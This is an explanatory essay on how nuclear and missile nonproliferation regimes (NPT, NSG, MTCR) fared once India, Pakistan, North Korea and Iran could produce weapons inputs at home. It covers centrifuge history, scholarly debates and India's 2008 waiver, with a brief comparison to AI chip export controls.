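# How nuclear and missile nonproliferation regimes fared once their targets could build for themselves

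## What the three regimes control and when denial stops binding

Governments rely on three main arrangements to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, nearly all states have renounced nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which dates from the mid-1970s, is a group of exporting governments that agree on conditions for selling nuclear goods. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, is a similar group for rockets and drones. All three arrangements depend in part on supplier denial, in which states that make a technology refuse to sell it, or its parts and materials, to a given state.

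Refusing to sell works best when the buyer has no other source. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran each developed an indigenous capability, meaning that they learned to produce controlled items at home, even if they still imported some parts, materials or machines. At some point denial stopped binding, meaning that a refusal to sell could no longer keep the state from the capability, though it might still slow the work or make it more expensive. Denial failed in all four cases, so judging how well the regimes have done also requires looking at the states that gave up or never tried.

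### The treaty

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the treaty text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, sets out the bargain between the two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them (Article I). The others promise not to make or acquire them (Article II). In return, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how for it (Article IV), and all parties commit to negotiating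 in good faith on disarmament (Article VI).

Under Article III, each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards are called full-scope because they apply to all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, wherever it is. Inspectors count uranium and plutonium but have no treaty mandate over missiles. They can report a suspected diversion but can't physically stop it.

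Article IV allows a party to build a uranium enrichment plant if it declares the plant and lets inspectors in. A state can therefore come quite close to having a weapon while complying with the treaty, a condition specialists call nuclear latency.

In the second paragraph of Article III, every party to the NPT undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. This condition applies only to the material involved in the transaction, so on the treaty's wording alone a supplier could sell to a state outside the NPT that kept other facilities closed to inspectors.

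Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what those events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, to which the NPT's drafters added the notice to the Security Council and the written explanation. These additions allow time for diplomacy but do little else. The withdrawing state judges its own reasons, and no article obliges it to return equipment or material that it bought while a member in good standing.

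### The nuclear suppliers

Article III left exporters unsure which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen states worked on the question at informal meetings in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). The Zangger Committee produced the Trigger List, so called because the sale of any item on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The committee also required that buyers promise not to use the goods for explosives and that they impose the same terms on anyone they resold them to.

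The committee consisted of treaty members and states about to join, and France, a major reactor exporter, was neither. In May 1974 India, also outside the treaty, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, with the help of technology from Canada and the United States. US officials were already uneasy about growing competition to sell reactors. The Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, authorized secret talks to bring the main suppliers together, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* relates. The talks became the NSG, which published its first guidelines in 1978. (The group gives 1975 as its founding year, though its own membership list dates seven governments to 1974.)

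The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments, including Russia and China, and keeps two control lists. The Trigger List, which it adopted from the Zangger Committee, covers items made for nuclear use: nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and related technology. A non-nuclear-weapon state must have full-scope safeguards to buy from this list, a stricter condition than the treaty sets. India has had an exemption since 2008.

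The Dual-Use List, added in 1992, covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also contribute substantially to a weapons programme. The group created it after discovering that an NPT party had bought uncontrolled dual-use items and used them to build Trigger List items itself. The group does not name the state, but the date and the Security Council action that followed fit Iraq.

Before adding a dual-use item, participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group ask whether proliferators have sought it and whether it can be controlled. They consider the number of possible suppliers and the size of the non-nuclear market. In effect, they concede that refusing to sell an item is pointless when too many firms can supply it. The entries are extremely specific. In 2025, for example, participants changed the outlet temperature at which controls apply to turboexpanders, a type of gas-cooling machine,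 and added helium to the entry (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

Each NSG government, rather than the group as a whole, licenses or refuses exports under its own law. When a government refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, which undertake to consult it before approving such a sale themselves. The guidelines are not legally binding. Changing them or admitting a new participant requires consensus, so any one of the 48 governments can block either.

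### The missile suppliers

The G7 countries set up the MTCR in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and in 1992 the partners widened its purpose to include missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding among its 35 partner states, which do not include China. It is not based on a treaty, and it has no inspectors or procedure for checking compliance.

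The MTCR's most restricted class, Category I, consists mainly of complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Under the *Guidelines for transfer*, partners apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and approve them only rarely. The guidelines rule out any export of factories that make Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive components and materials, as well as complete systems that reach 300 km with a smaller payload, and governments have much more latitude to export these.

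The MTCR says in its guidelines that it does not intend to impede space programmes, but it also acknowledges that the technology in a satellite launcher is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. A large launcher therefore falls into Category I.

Each government decides how strictly to apply the regime's controls. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, called the regime a series of political commitments. Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, was explaining a new American interpretation of the "strong presumption" for one class of drones. The United States had tried to get the regime's controls reformed before it adopted this interpretation as national policy.

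The MTCR also differs from the nuclear arrangements in the target's own obligations. A state that joins the NPT promises not to build a bomb, so other governments can accuse it of breaking its word if it does. No comparable global treaty forbids states to build ballistic missiles. A state outside the MTCR that develops a Category I rocket at home has broken no promise to the regime, and the partners have little to invoke against it beyond their refusal to help.

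### Why the material is the main hurdle

A nuclear explosive needs a core of material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and no such material occurs in nature in usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about 1% heavier, so no simple chemical step can separate the two. Enrichment plants repeat a tiny separation many times, now usually in long chains of gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at very high speed. The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The state must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel in a shielded chemical plant, a step known as reprocessing. Both routes require big, costly, specialized facilities and leave material that inspectors can measure. Designing the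 weapon is also hard, but it is less of an obstacle. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, whereas producing uranium and plutonium had consumed roughly four-fifths of the wartime programme's budget. The Trigger List therefore concentrates on enrichment and reprocessing. Low enrichment levels are also less reassuring than they sound. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching the 3.67% that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran takes more than half of the effort needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes well over nine-tenths.

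### Degrees of making it at home

"Indigenous" is a word that governments like to use about their weapons, and it covers very different situations. The centrifuge is a convenient example.

A state with the least capability imports rotors, bearings and motors and assembles them. A supplier can halt the work by refusing to sell, and because the parts are made for nuclear use, they are the kind of item the Trigger List covers.

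At the next stage, a state copies a design from drawings or a sample machine, though it may still buy the most difficult components. Withholding finished centrifuges then achieves little, and suppliers need to guard knowledge, which is harder to stop at a border than equipment. Both supplier clubs control technology as well as hardware. The MTCR's guidelines also require a buyer to promise not to replicate certain items without the seller's consent, but this safeguard depends on the buyer keeping its word.

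A more capable state makes parts such as rotors itself, importing high-strength steel or carbon fibre and the machine tools to shape them. Iraq did this before 1991, and the suppliers responded with the Dual-Use List. But these goods have many legitimate buyers and often many sellers, and a machine tool keeps making parts for years after a single delivery.

With full domestic production the state makes the steel, the fibre and the tools as well. The suppliers then have nothing left to refuse.

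Real programmes mix these levels. A country may cast its own rocket motors but import guidance components, or run centrifuges of a copied design on foreign electronics. Whether denial binds depends on whether the state can buy the parts it doesn't make, so the share of home-made parts doesn't settle the question. If a state makes 95% of a missile but has to buy the rest from two firms in countries that won't sell to it, denial still binds. If another state imports half of its missile from a market with fifty sellers, denial has probably stopped binding even though the state is far from self-sufficient.

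### A decision rule

Capability is only part of the story, because most states that could build a bomb have not. A simple rule helps to keep the other influences apart. It is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to data. A state builds if

V > C + P + B

where V is the value of the weapon to the state, C the cost of producing it, P the expected punishment (the probability of being punished multiplied by the damage) and B the benefits forgone, such as reactor sales or loans that would otherwise have come its way.

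The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. The weapon is worth 100. The state sees a 50% chance of losing 60 to sanctions, so P is 30. It would also lose 20 in trade. Production would cost 30 if suppliers were willing to sell and 70 if they refused.

| Situation | V | C | P | B | C + P + B | Builds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers sell freely | 100 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
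| Suppliers refuse | 100 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 120 | No |
| Suppliers refuse, but the state has learned to produce at home | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 | Yes |
| As above, with the chance of sanctions raised to 70% | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 102 | No |
| Home production, with the original chance of sanctions, but an ally's guarantee makes the bomb less valuable | 85 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 | No |

Denial changes only C. With these figures, it binds as long as production costs more than 50, the weapon's value after subtracting punishment and lost trade. Once learning at home brings the cost down to 40, denial no longer binds, though the state still pays 10 more than it would in an open market. To restrain the state after that, other governments have to make punishment more likely or more severe, put more trade at stake, or reduce the state's reasons for wanting the weapon.

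The three regimes affect these terms unevenly. Safeguards raise P by making cheating more likely to be caught, and the civil trade that NPT members can expect adds to B. The NSG acts mostly on C, but it also gives states under full-scope safeguards something to lose, because it reserves reactors and fuel for them. The MTCR acts almost entirely on C. Its partners have explicitly stated that membership brings no entitlement to one another's technology, so they have little to offer a state that shows restraint.

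The arithmetic leaves out some effects of denial. A refused order can alert an intelligence service to what a buyer wants, which raises the chance of punishment. Denial may also hurt national pride and so make the weapon more attractive. The rule also ignores time, although a government may change or a war may end during several years of delay. Timing matters for punishment too, because sanctions deter while they are still a threat, and a state that has already absorbed them and built its bomb has less reason to turn back.

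### Where the four states stand

The table gives the position in November 2026.

| State | NPT | First nuclear test | Missiles produced at home | NSG | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | May 1974 | Yes, including the Prithvi and Agni series | Outside; applied in 2016; may buy for safeguarded civil plants under the 2008 waiver | Partner since 2016 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | May 1998 | Yes, including the Shaheen and Ghauri series | Outside; applied in 2016; no waiver | Outside |
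| North Korea | Joined in 1985; announced withdrawal in January 2003 | October 2006 | Yes, including intercontinental missiles of the Hwasong series | Outside | Outside |
| Iran | Party since 1970; referred to the Security Council for non-compliance in September 2026 | None | Yes, including the Shahab-3 and Sejjil | Outside | Outside |

India's row is the exception. It has nuclear weapons and no full-scope safeguards, yet one supplier group has admitted it and the other, the NSG, has agreed to trade with it. The waiver that allows this trade, *India NSG Exemption* (2008), limits Trigger List sales to civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India is not a full NSG member because admission requires consensus, and the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) points out that the support of most participants, including the United States and Russia, is not enough. In June 2026 India was still collecting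 endorsements, the latest from Slovakia.

North Korea's status under the treaty has never been settled. Its government argued in 2003 that it had already served nearly all of the three months' notice during its earlier withdrawal in 1993 and did not need to give more. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the other parties had by then issued no statement on the matter.

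Iran is the only one of the four whose membership in the treaty is undisputed, but that membership looks fragile. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that IAEA inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, and that the September referral was the first in 20 years. Iranian legislators have registered bills to withdraw from the NPT. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported in November 2026 that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security commission, said parliament would pass such a bill quickly once the state's leadership made the decision.

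People who work on AI policy turn to this history because the United States has, since October 2022, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make them. These chips resemble enriched uranium in that they are a scarce physical input, very hard to make, and a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries control the critical steps. China is also developing its own technology, as the four states did, and Huawei already has a Chinese-designed line of AI chips called Ascend. But a single bomb changes a state's position, while compute, the total processing capacity available for AI, depends on the number of chips as well as their quality. A country that can make a good chip may still be unable to make enough of them, so denial could keep binding after its first home-made chip works.

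## What states could build without outside supply

Producing the material for a bomb was hardest in 1945 and had become much easier before governments set up any of the three regimes.

### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The wartime United States' largest enrichment plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through a very long series of porous barriers. The main plant consisted of 54 adjoining four-storey buildings in a U almost half a mile long, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Running it took some 12,000 people at the wartime peak and, by 1945, nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit used, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Few countries could have afforded such a plant, and they would have had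 trouble hiding it.

The Manhattan Project had also tried centrifuges, but they kept breaking down, and the project's director, General Leslie Groves, stopped the work. The Soviet Union did better, with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, left Soviet custody in 1956, briefed American officials the next year and then repeated his work at the University of Virginia. His machine was far simpler than anything the Americans or West Germans were developing, and it ran without crashing.

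The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge, to find out how easily other countries could build gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component in-house and to run a cascade, a set of linked centrifuges, at 80% efficiency. The team had advantages that a poor country would lack, including Gernot Zippe's centrifuge results and an advanced industrial economy.

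In a passage that Milan quotes, Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

In the decision rule, the centrifuge lowered C, the cost of production, and it also lowered P, the expected punishment, because a small plant is hard to find. Union Carbide's analysts estimated in 1960 that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant. NPT inspectors work mainly from what a state declares, so they might miss a plant this small if the government did not declare it. Export officials have a similar problem because a small plant needs only small orders, which are easier to pass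 off as ordinary industrial purchases.

The technical requirements also haven't risen. A centrifuge of 1960s quality is still good enough for making a bomb, while manufacturing tools and access to information have improved almost everywhere. Civil industry has adopted centrifuges too. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote in 2008 that centrifuges were the main method of enrichment and would soon replace the last two diffusion plants, in the United States and France.

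### What American officials expected

Governments were restricting access to centrifuges before the NPT existed. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity machines from a West German firm, but the Allied occupation authorities refused to allow the sale. In 1960 the United States began persuading Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep new centrifuge research secret. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, shows from declassified records that officials had modest hopes for the policy. AEC chairman John McCone doubted that anyone could control the secret but thought the attempt "worth trying". One of his AEC colleagues thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology. British experts argued that scientists had already published enough for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could still produce weapon material.

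Union Carbide's analysts grouped countries by industrial development and estimated how long each group would need to produce highly enriched uranium with a small centrifuge plant. In 1964 they revised the estimates and added a case in which the country knew something about American progress.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
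|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Egypt | 8 years, with help from a highly industrial country | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The analysts had become more cautious after their colleagues built the machines. Their 1964 figures imply that keeping American work secret would delay a capable country by only two or three years. They expected outside help to determine whether the weakest countries, including Pakistan, succeeded. They put India in the intermediate class, which would have to import some equipment.

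In late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information on nuclear weapons. This secrecy held for about fifteen years, until the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from a Dutch plant.

### Kemp's twenty countries

Half a century after those estimates, Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states can build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or any material that exporters could usefully control. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and used once-secret American and British government studies. He and his team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

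Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to the article, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now muster the same resources. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technological barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the Nuclear Suppliers Group was writing its first guidelines just as the centrifuges it sought to control were becoming easier to make.

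The counts differ somewhat between accounts. Kemp spoke of 21 programmes in the interview. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, wrote in a reply titled *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of twenty states had managed without outside help. That may be a separate tally, since a small team can still have had foreign advice.

Kemp's cases include only countries that worked on centrifuges and leave out any government that decided the job was beyond its means, so fourteen out of twenty is not the chance that any given country would succeed. The independent developers also include Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry than most of the states that worry suppliers today.

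This history is still strong evidence of feasibility. If a dozen or more small teams have built working machines, a lack of foreign equipment can't be an absolute barrier. The history is much weaker evidence about policy. Kemp concludes that today's controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied, but nobody can observe what those governments would have done under rules that did not yet exist. Some would surely have carried on. Others might have switched to plutonium or dropped the project because of its cost.

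Kemp wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek the bomb. He suggests they could ease the security threats a state faces and strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, so that leaders who sought them would more likely be condemned than admired. This advice follows from the decision rule if C really is low almost everywhere. Italy and Sweden stopped short of a weapon, as most centrifuge countries have. Kemp attributes such restraint largely to these countries' economic and security ties with countries like the United States.

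He does not propose abolishing export controls. He thinks they still restrict high-performance centrifuges and routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges.

### Why weapons programmes kept buying abroad

*Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, by Albright, Brannan and Stricker, calls it "a common misperception" that countries build nuclear weapons largely on their own. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, by Albright, Stricker and Wood, reports that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had sought or obtained nuclear weapons over fifty years depended importantly on foreign supplies.

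These findings conflict with Kemp's less than they seem to. Kemp counted countries that developed centrifuges, many of which never tried to build a bomb, whereas Albright and his co-authors counted weapons programmes, which need much more than centrifuges. A country that bought a part abroad may also have been able to make it, since importing is often quicker and cheaper.

But these governments placed the order knowing that a customs officer or an intelligence agency might discover it, so making the goods at home must have looked considerably worse. The purchases also continued after a programme had its own plant. NTI's *New article and story map detail state-sponsored nuclear dual-use trafficking* describes how pressure transducers, gauges that enrichment plants need, went from Massachusetts to Iran's plant at Natanz despite American export controls.

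### Why later projects took longer

New nuclear powers have arrived more slowly since the 1970s, which is puzzling if the technology has been within reach since then. The political scientist Jacques Hymans set out this puzzle in a 2012 book, which McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) discuss with him in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. All seven weapons projects that began between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Ten more have begun since 1970. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, after 17 years on average, though three projects are too few for a reliable average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed. Iran's outcome was open when Hymans wrote, and Iran has still not tested a weapon.

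In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans blames bad management for poor progress in nuclear weapons programs. He argues that scientists and engineers need ample resources, control over their own work and an emotional commitment to the project, usually out of national pride. Rulers in states with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to leave them alone, while rulers who govern through personal patronage tend to interfere and harm the work.

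He mainly contrasts Iraq with China. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took over the nuclear project in 1987 and stifled it with political control. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected his scientists from Mao's interference, and they tested a bomb in 1964. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, but by then much of the country's scientific talent had emigrated.

Two participants in the roundtable accept that management matters but doubt that it explains as much as Hymans claims. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam largely left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987 and still got little from them. He thinks Iraq was also short of technical staff and had weak industry, and he asks why the same regime managed to produce missiles and chemical weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union, a patronage state by Hymans's standard, ran the second most efficient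 project in history. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that an exceptional manager can overcome.

Fuhrmann's other objection, which matters more for judging supplier denial, is that Hymans never properly tests management against other explanations, such as export controls. The slowdown began at about the time the NPT came into force, suppliers began to coordinate, and the typical project moved from large industrial powers to poorer countries. Poor management, weak industry and supplier denial would each produce longer projects and more failures, and seventeen cases are too few to separate their effects.

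Kemp and Hymans agree more than their titles suggest, since both stress how well a project is run. Kemp told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for internal reasons. They disagree about how a refusal to sell affects a badly run project. Kemp thinks that technical obstacles can make its internal weaknesses worse. Hymans holds that such a project gains little from foreign help, which may even harm it, for instance by giving good scientists a way to leave. If he is right, selling to badly run projects carries little risk, and refusing to sell matters mostly against well-run projects, which are also the most able to do without foreign supply. Fuhrmann finds Hymans's argument hard to believe outside Yugoslavia, and suggests that Iraq, Libya and Syria would have had a better chance of success with more foreign training.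 His objection seems stronger, given how hard such states have worked to buy abroad.

### How soon, how reliably and how many

A country that can build centrifuges may still need a long time to do so. Kampani observed in 2013 that Iran had been struggling with enrichment for nearly 25 years, and Iran had foreign designs to work from. Even the optimistic 1960 estimates were five to eight years, which is long enough for other governments to notice and respond.

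Reliability is a separate problem. A single working centrifuge is of little use, and in 1960 Union Carbide's analysts knew of nobody who had linked even two. Experienced engineers can struggle with more ambitious designs. By 2012 an American plan to install over 11,000 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, had run into serious technical and financial trouble. Kemp's argument concerns basic centrifuges, which are much easier to get right, though Jenkins notes that export controls still make a state spend time on troubleshooting that a supplier could have helped it avoid.

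The number of bombs a state wants may matter most. Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant would produce uranium for five bombs in five years, which might be enough to deter a neighbour. To make fifty in the same time, a state would need either ten such plants, all of them hidden, or better machines. Controls still make those better machines somewhat harder to get, so they may still limit the size of an arsenal after they can no longer prevent the first bomb.

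## India: cut off, self-reliant, then admitted

India had most of what it needed for a plutonium bomb before any country refused to sell it nuclear technology. Britain supplied the design and the enriched uranium for its first reactor, according to *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006). Canada then supplied CIRUS, a research reactor that started up in 1960, and the United States provided its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India extracted plutonium from CIRUS's spent fuel at Trombay, near Bombay, in a plant that followed an American design. Its first power reactors also came from the United States and Canada.

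The device that India exploded in May 1974 used about 6 kg of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India called the explosion "peaceful," a label that was legally useful. Hibbs (2024) writes in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that Canada's agreement for the reactor may have permitted a peaceful explosion, but that the American agreement for the heavy water expressly ruled one out. The State Department had told its embassy in India in 1970 that developing a peaceful nuclear explosive amounted to developing nuclear weapons.

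Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and Congress passed a law that blocked American nuclear trade with the country. These measures came too late to hinder India's bomb program much. Indian engineers kept CIRUS running, and in 1985 they started up Dhruva, a reactor more than twice as powerful. Mian and his co-authors estimate that each year CIRUS could make about 9 kg of weapon-grade plutonium and Dhruva about 23 kg, together enough for six or seven weapons. India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-armed state.

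### What the refusal cost

The cutoff did most of its harm to India's electricity supply. Two early reactors in Rajasthan share a Canadian design. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (Rajaraman, 2008) lists the first as entering service in December 1973 and the second, which India had to finish without Canada, in April 1981. Indian engineers went on to build more reactors on the Canadian pattern, along with plants to make their own heavy water, but the reactors stayed small, and until 2005 none they completed exceeded 220 megawatts (MW).

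By 2006 India had 15 power reactors, which supplied about 3% of its electricity. Two 1,000 MW Russian reactors then under construction at Kudankulam would increase the country's nuclear capacity by more than half. India could buy them because the Soviet Union had agreed to the sale in 1988, four years before the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

India then ran short of uranium. Its reactors depended on domestic mines, except for two American-built reactors at Tarapur that used imported fuel. Mian and colleagues estimated that India needed about 475 tonnes in 2006, with 430 for power reactors, 35 for CIRUS and Dhruva, and 10 for enrichment. The mines produced less than 300 tonnes a year. Stocks from earlier years covered the gap, but Mian and colleagues expected them to run out in 2007. An Indian official told the BBC in 2005 that without the American deal the country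 would have had to start closing its reactors.

The power stations were already running well below capacity. Rajaraman's figures imply that the reactors outside safeguards produced about 15 terawatt-hours in the year to mid-2007. They could have produced about 26 at full power, so they ran at a little under 60% of capacity. According to a projection in Arms Control Today's *Reshaping the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal to Lessen the Nonproliferation Losses*, the reactors that used Indian fuel would fall to about 50% if India could neither import uranium nor open new mines.

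India had enough uranium in the ground to supply 10,000 MW of reactors for about 40 years. But the ore is low-grade, people living near the mines worried about their health, and state governments held back licences for new mines. Arms Control Today also cites bad planning. Because India couldn't import uranium to make up the shortfall, its failure to open mines on time led to a shortage of electricity.

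Throughout the shortage, the government kept its two weapons reactors fully fuelled and let the power stations run short of fuel. In the decision rule, denial had largely stopped raising C, the cost of producing the weapon, and was instead reducing the benefits of trade. India put up with that loss for more than thirty years without giving up the bomb.

### An engine without the know-how

The MTCR also came late. India put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1980, seven years before the regime existed. The first stage of its Agni missile, first tested in 1989, came from that rocket. *India in the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Biswas 2015) quotes the missile analyst Aaron Karp, who wrote that a country able to orbit a satellite is at most a few years away from an intermediate-range missile.

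India's space agency, ISRO, needed a cryogenic engine to launch heavy communications satellites. Such an engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold, and gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than engines that burn ordinary rocket fuels. ISRO had a contract with Glavkosmos, the Russian space-export agency, for engines and the technology to make them. In 1992 the United States sanctioned both agencies under its missile-control rules (Nayan and Kolås, *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, 2016). The next year Russia agreed to deliver a few finished engines but withheld the production technology.

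ISRO launched its heavier rockets with Russian engines while it developed its own. An Indian cryogenic engine first flew in April 2010, but the launch failed. The first success came in January 2014, about 22 years after the sanctions.

Blocking the transfer of Russian rocket-engine technology delayed India's satellite launches for years but did little to restrain its missiles. The engines used liquid hydrogen, which boils away unless crews load it shortly before launch. That is a serious drawback in a weapon that must be ready at short notice, and the Agni missiles that India deployed use solid fuel. The Americans did have a reason to insist, since the MTCR makes no exception for civilian rockets, and a Russian transfer of a production line for large rocket engines would have set a precedent for other exporters.

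### The bargain, 2005 to 2008

George W. Bush's future cabinet members were preparing for nuclear cooperation with India before he took office in January 2001, according to Hibbs. They saw a stronger India as a counterweight to China. An American official later said that a partnership accord signed in January 2004 was meant to help India become a major world power, according to the Arms Control Association.

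Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, outlined a deal on 18 July 2005. Bush promised to seek changes in American law and NSG rules so that India could buy civil nuclear goods. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. India would also continue the nuclear test moratorium it had declared after 1998, support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and bring its export controls into line with those of the NSG and the MTCR.

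In March 2006 Singh presented the separation plan to parliament. It divided 22 power reactors, some still under construction, as follows.

| Reactors | Number | Capacity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 6 | 2,620 MW | Safeguards already required, because India had bought them abroad |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 | 1,760 MW | Safeguards phased in by 2014 |
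| Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 | 2,350 MW | No safeguards |

India agreed to close CIRUS in 2010. It kept Dhruva outside safeguards, along with its enrichment plants and its breeder reactors, which are designed to make more plutonium than they consume. It also kept the right to decide whether any future reactor would be civil or military.

Congress passed the enabling law, the Hyde Act, in December 2006. It required the president to tell Congress about significant changes in India's production of weapons or fissile material. According to *India, Pakistan and the NSG* (Stewart and Sultan, 2019), administrations were apparently not sending such reports by 2019.

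The remaining steps came in 2008. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement written for India. On 5 September Pranab Mukherjee, the foreign minister, restated India's commitments, and the next day, after heavy American pressure on reluctant members, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to the waiver. Three days later India notified the MTCR that it would follow the regime's guidelines. India and the United States signed their cooperation agreement in October.

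Earlier that year, the article in Arms Control Today had urged the suppliers to use their leverage while they still had it, by making trade conditional on India not testing again and pressing for a cap on fissile material. The waiver mentions India's test moratorium, but it does not end trade automatically if India tests, and it sets no cap. The suppliers would find it hard to revoke the waiver, because that too would require a consensus.

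### Three clubs out of four

India applied to join the MTCR in June 2015. Italy held up the application because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had charged with murder, according to *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Chaurasiya and Yadav, 2024). India joined on 27 June 2016. It entered the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, in 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, in 2018.

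Days before the MTCR admitted India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) met in Seoul and failed to agree on India's application. China, which belongs to the NSG but not the MTCR, could block only the NSG application. It wanted criteria that would apply equally to all states outside the NPT, including its ally Pakistan, to which it was selling reactors. Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on such criteria. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others suspected his proposal favoured India.

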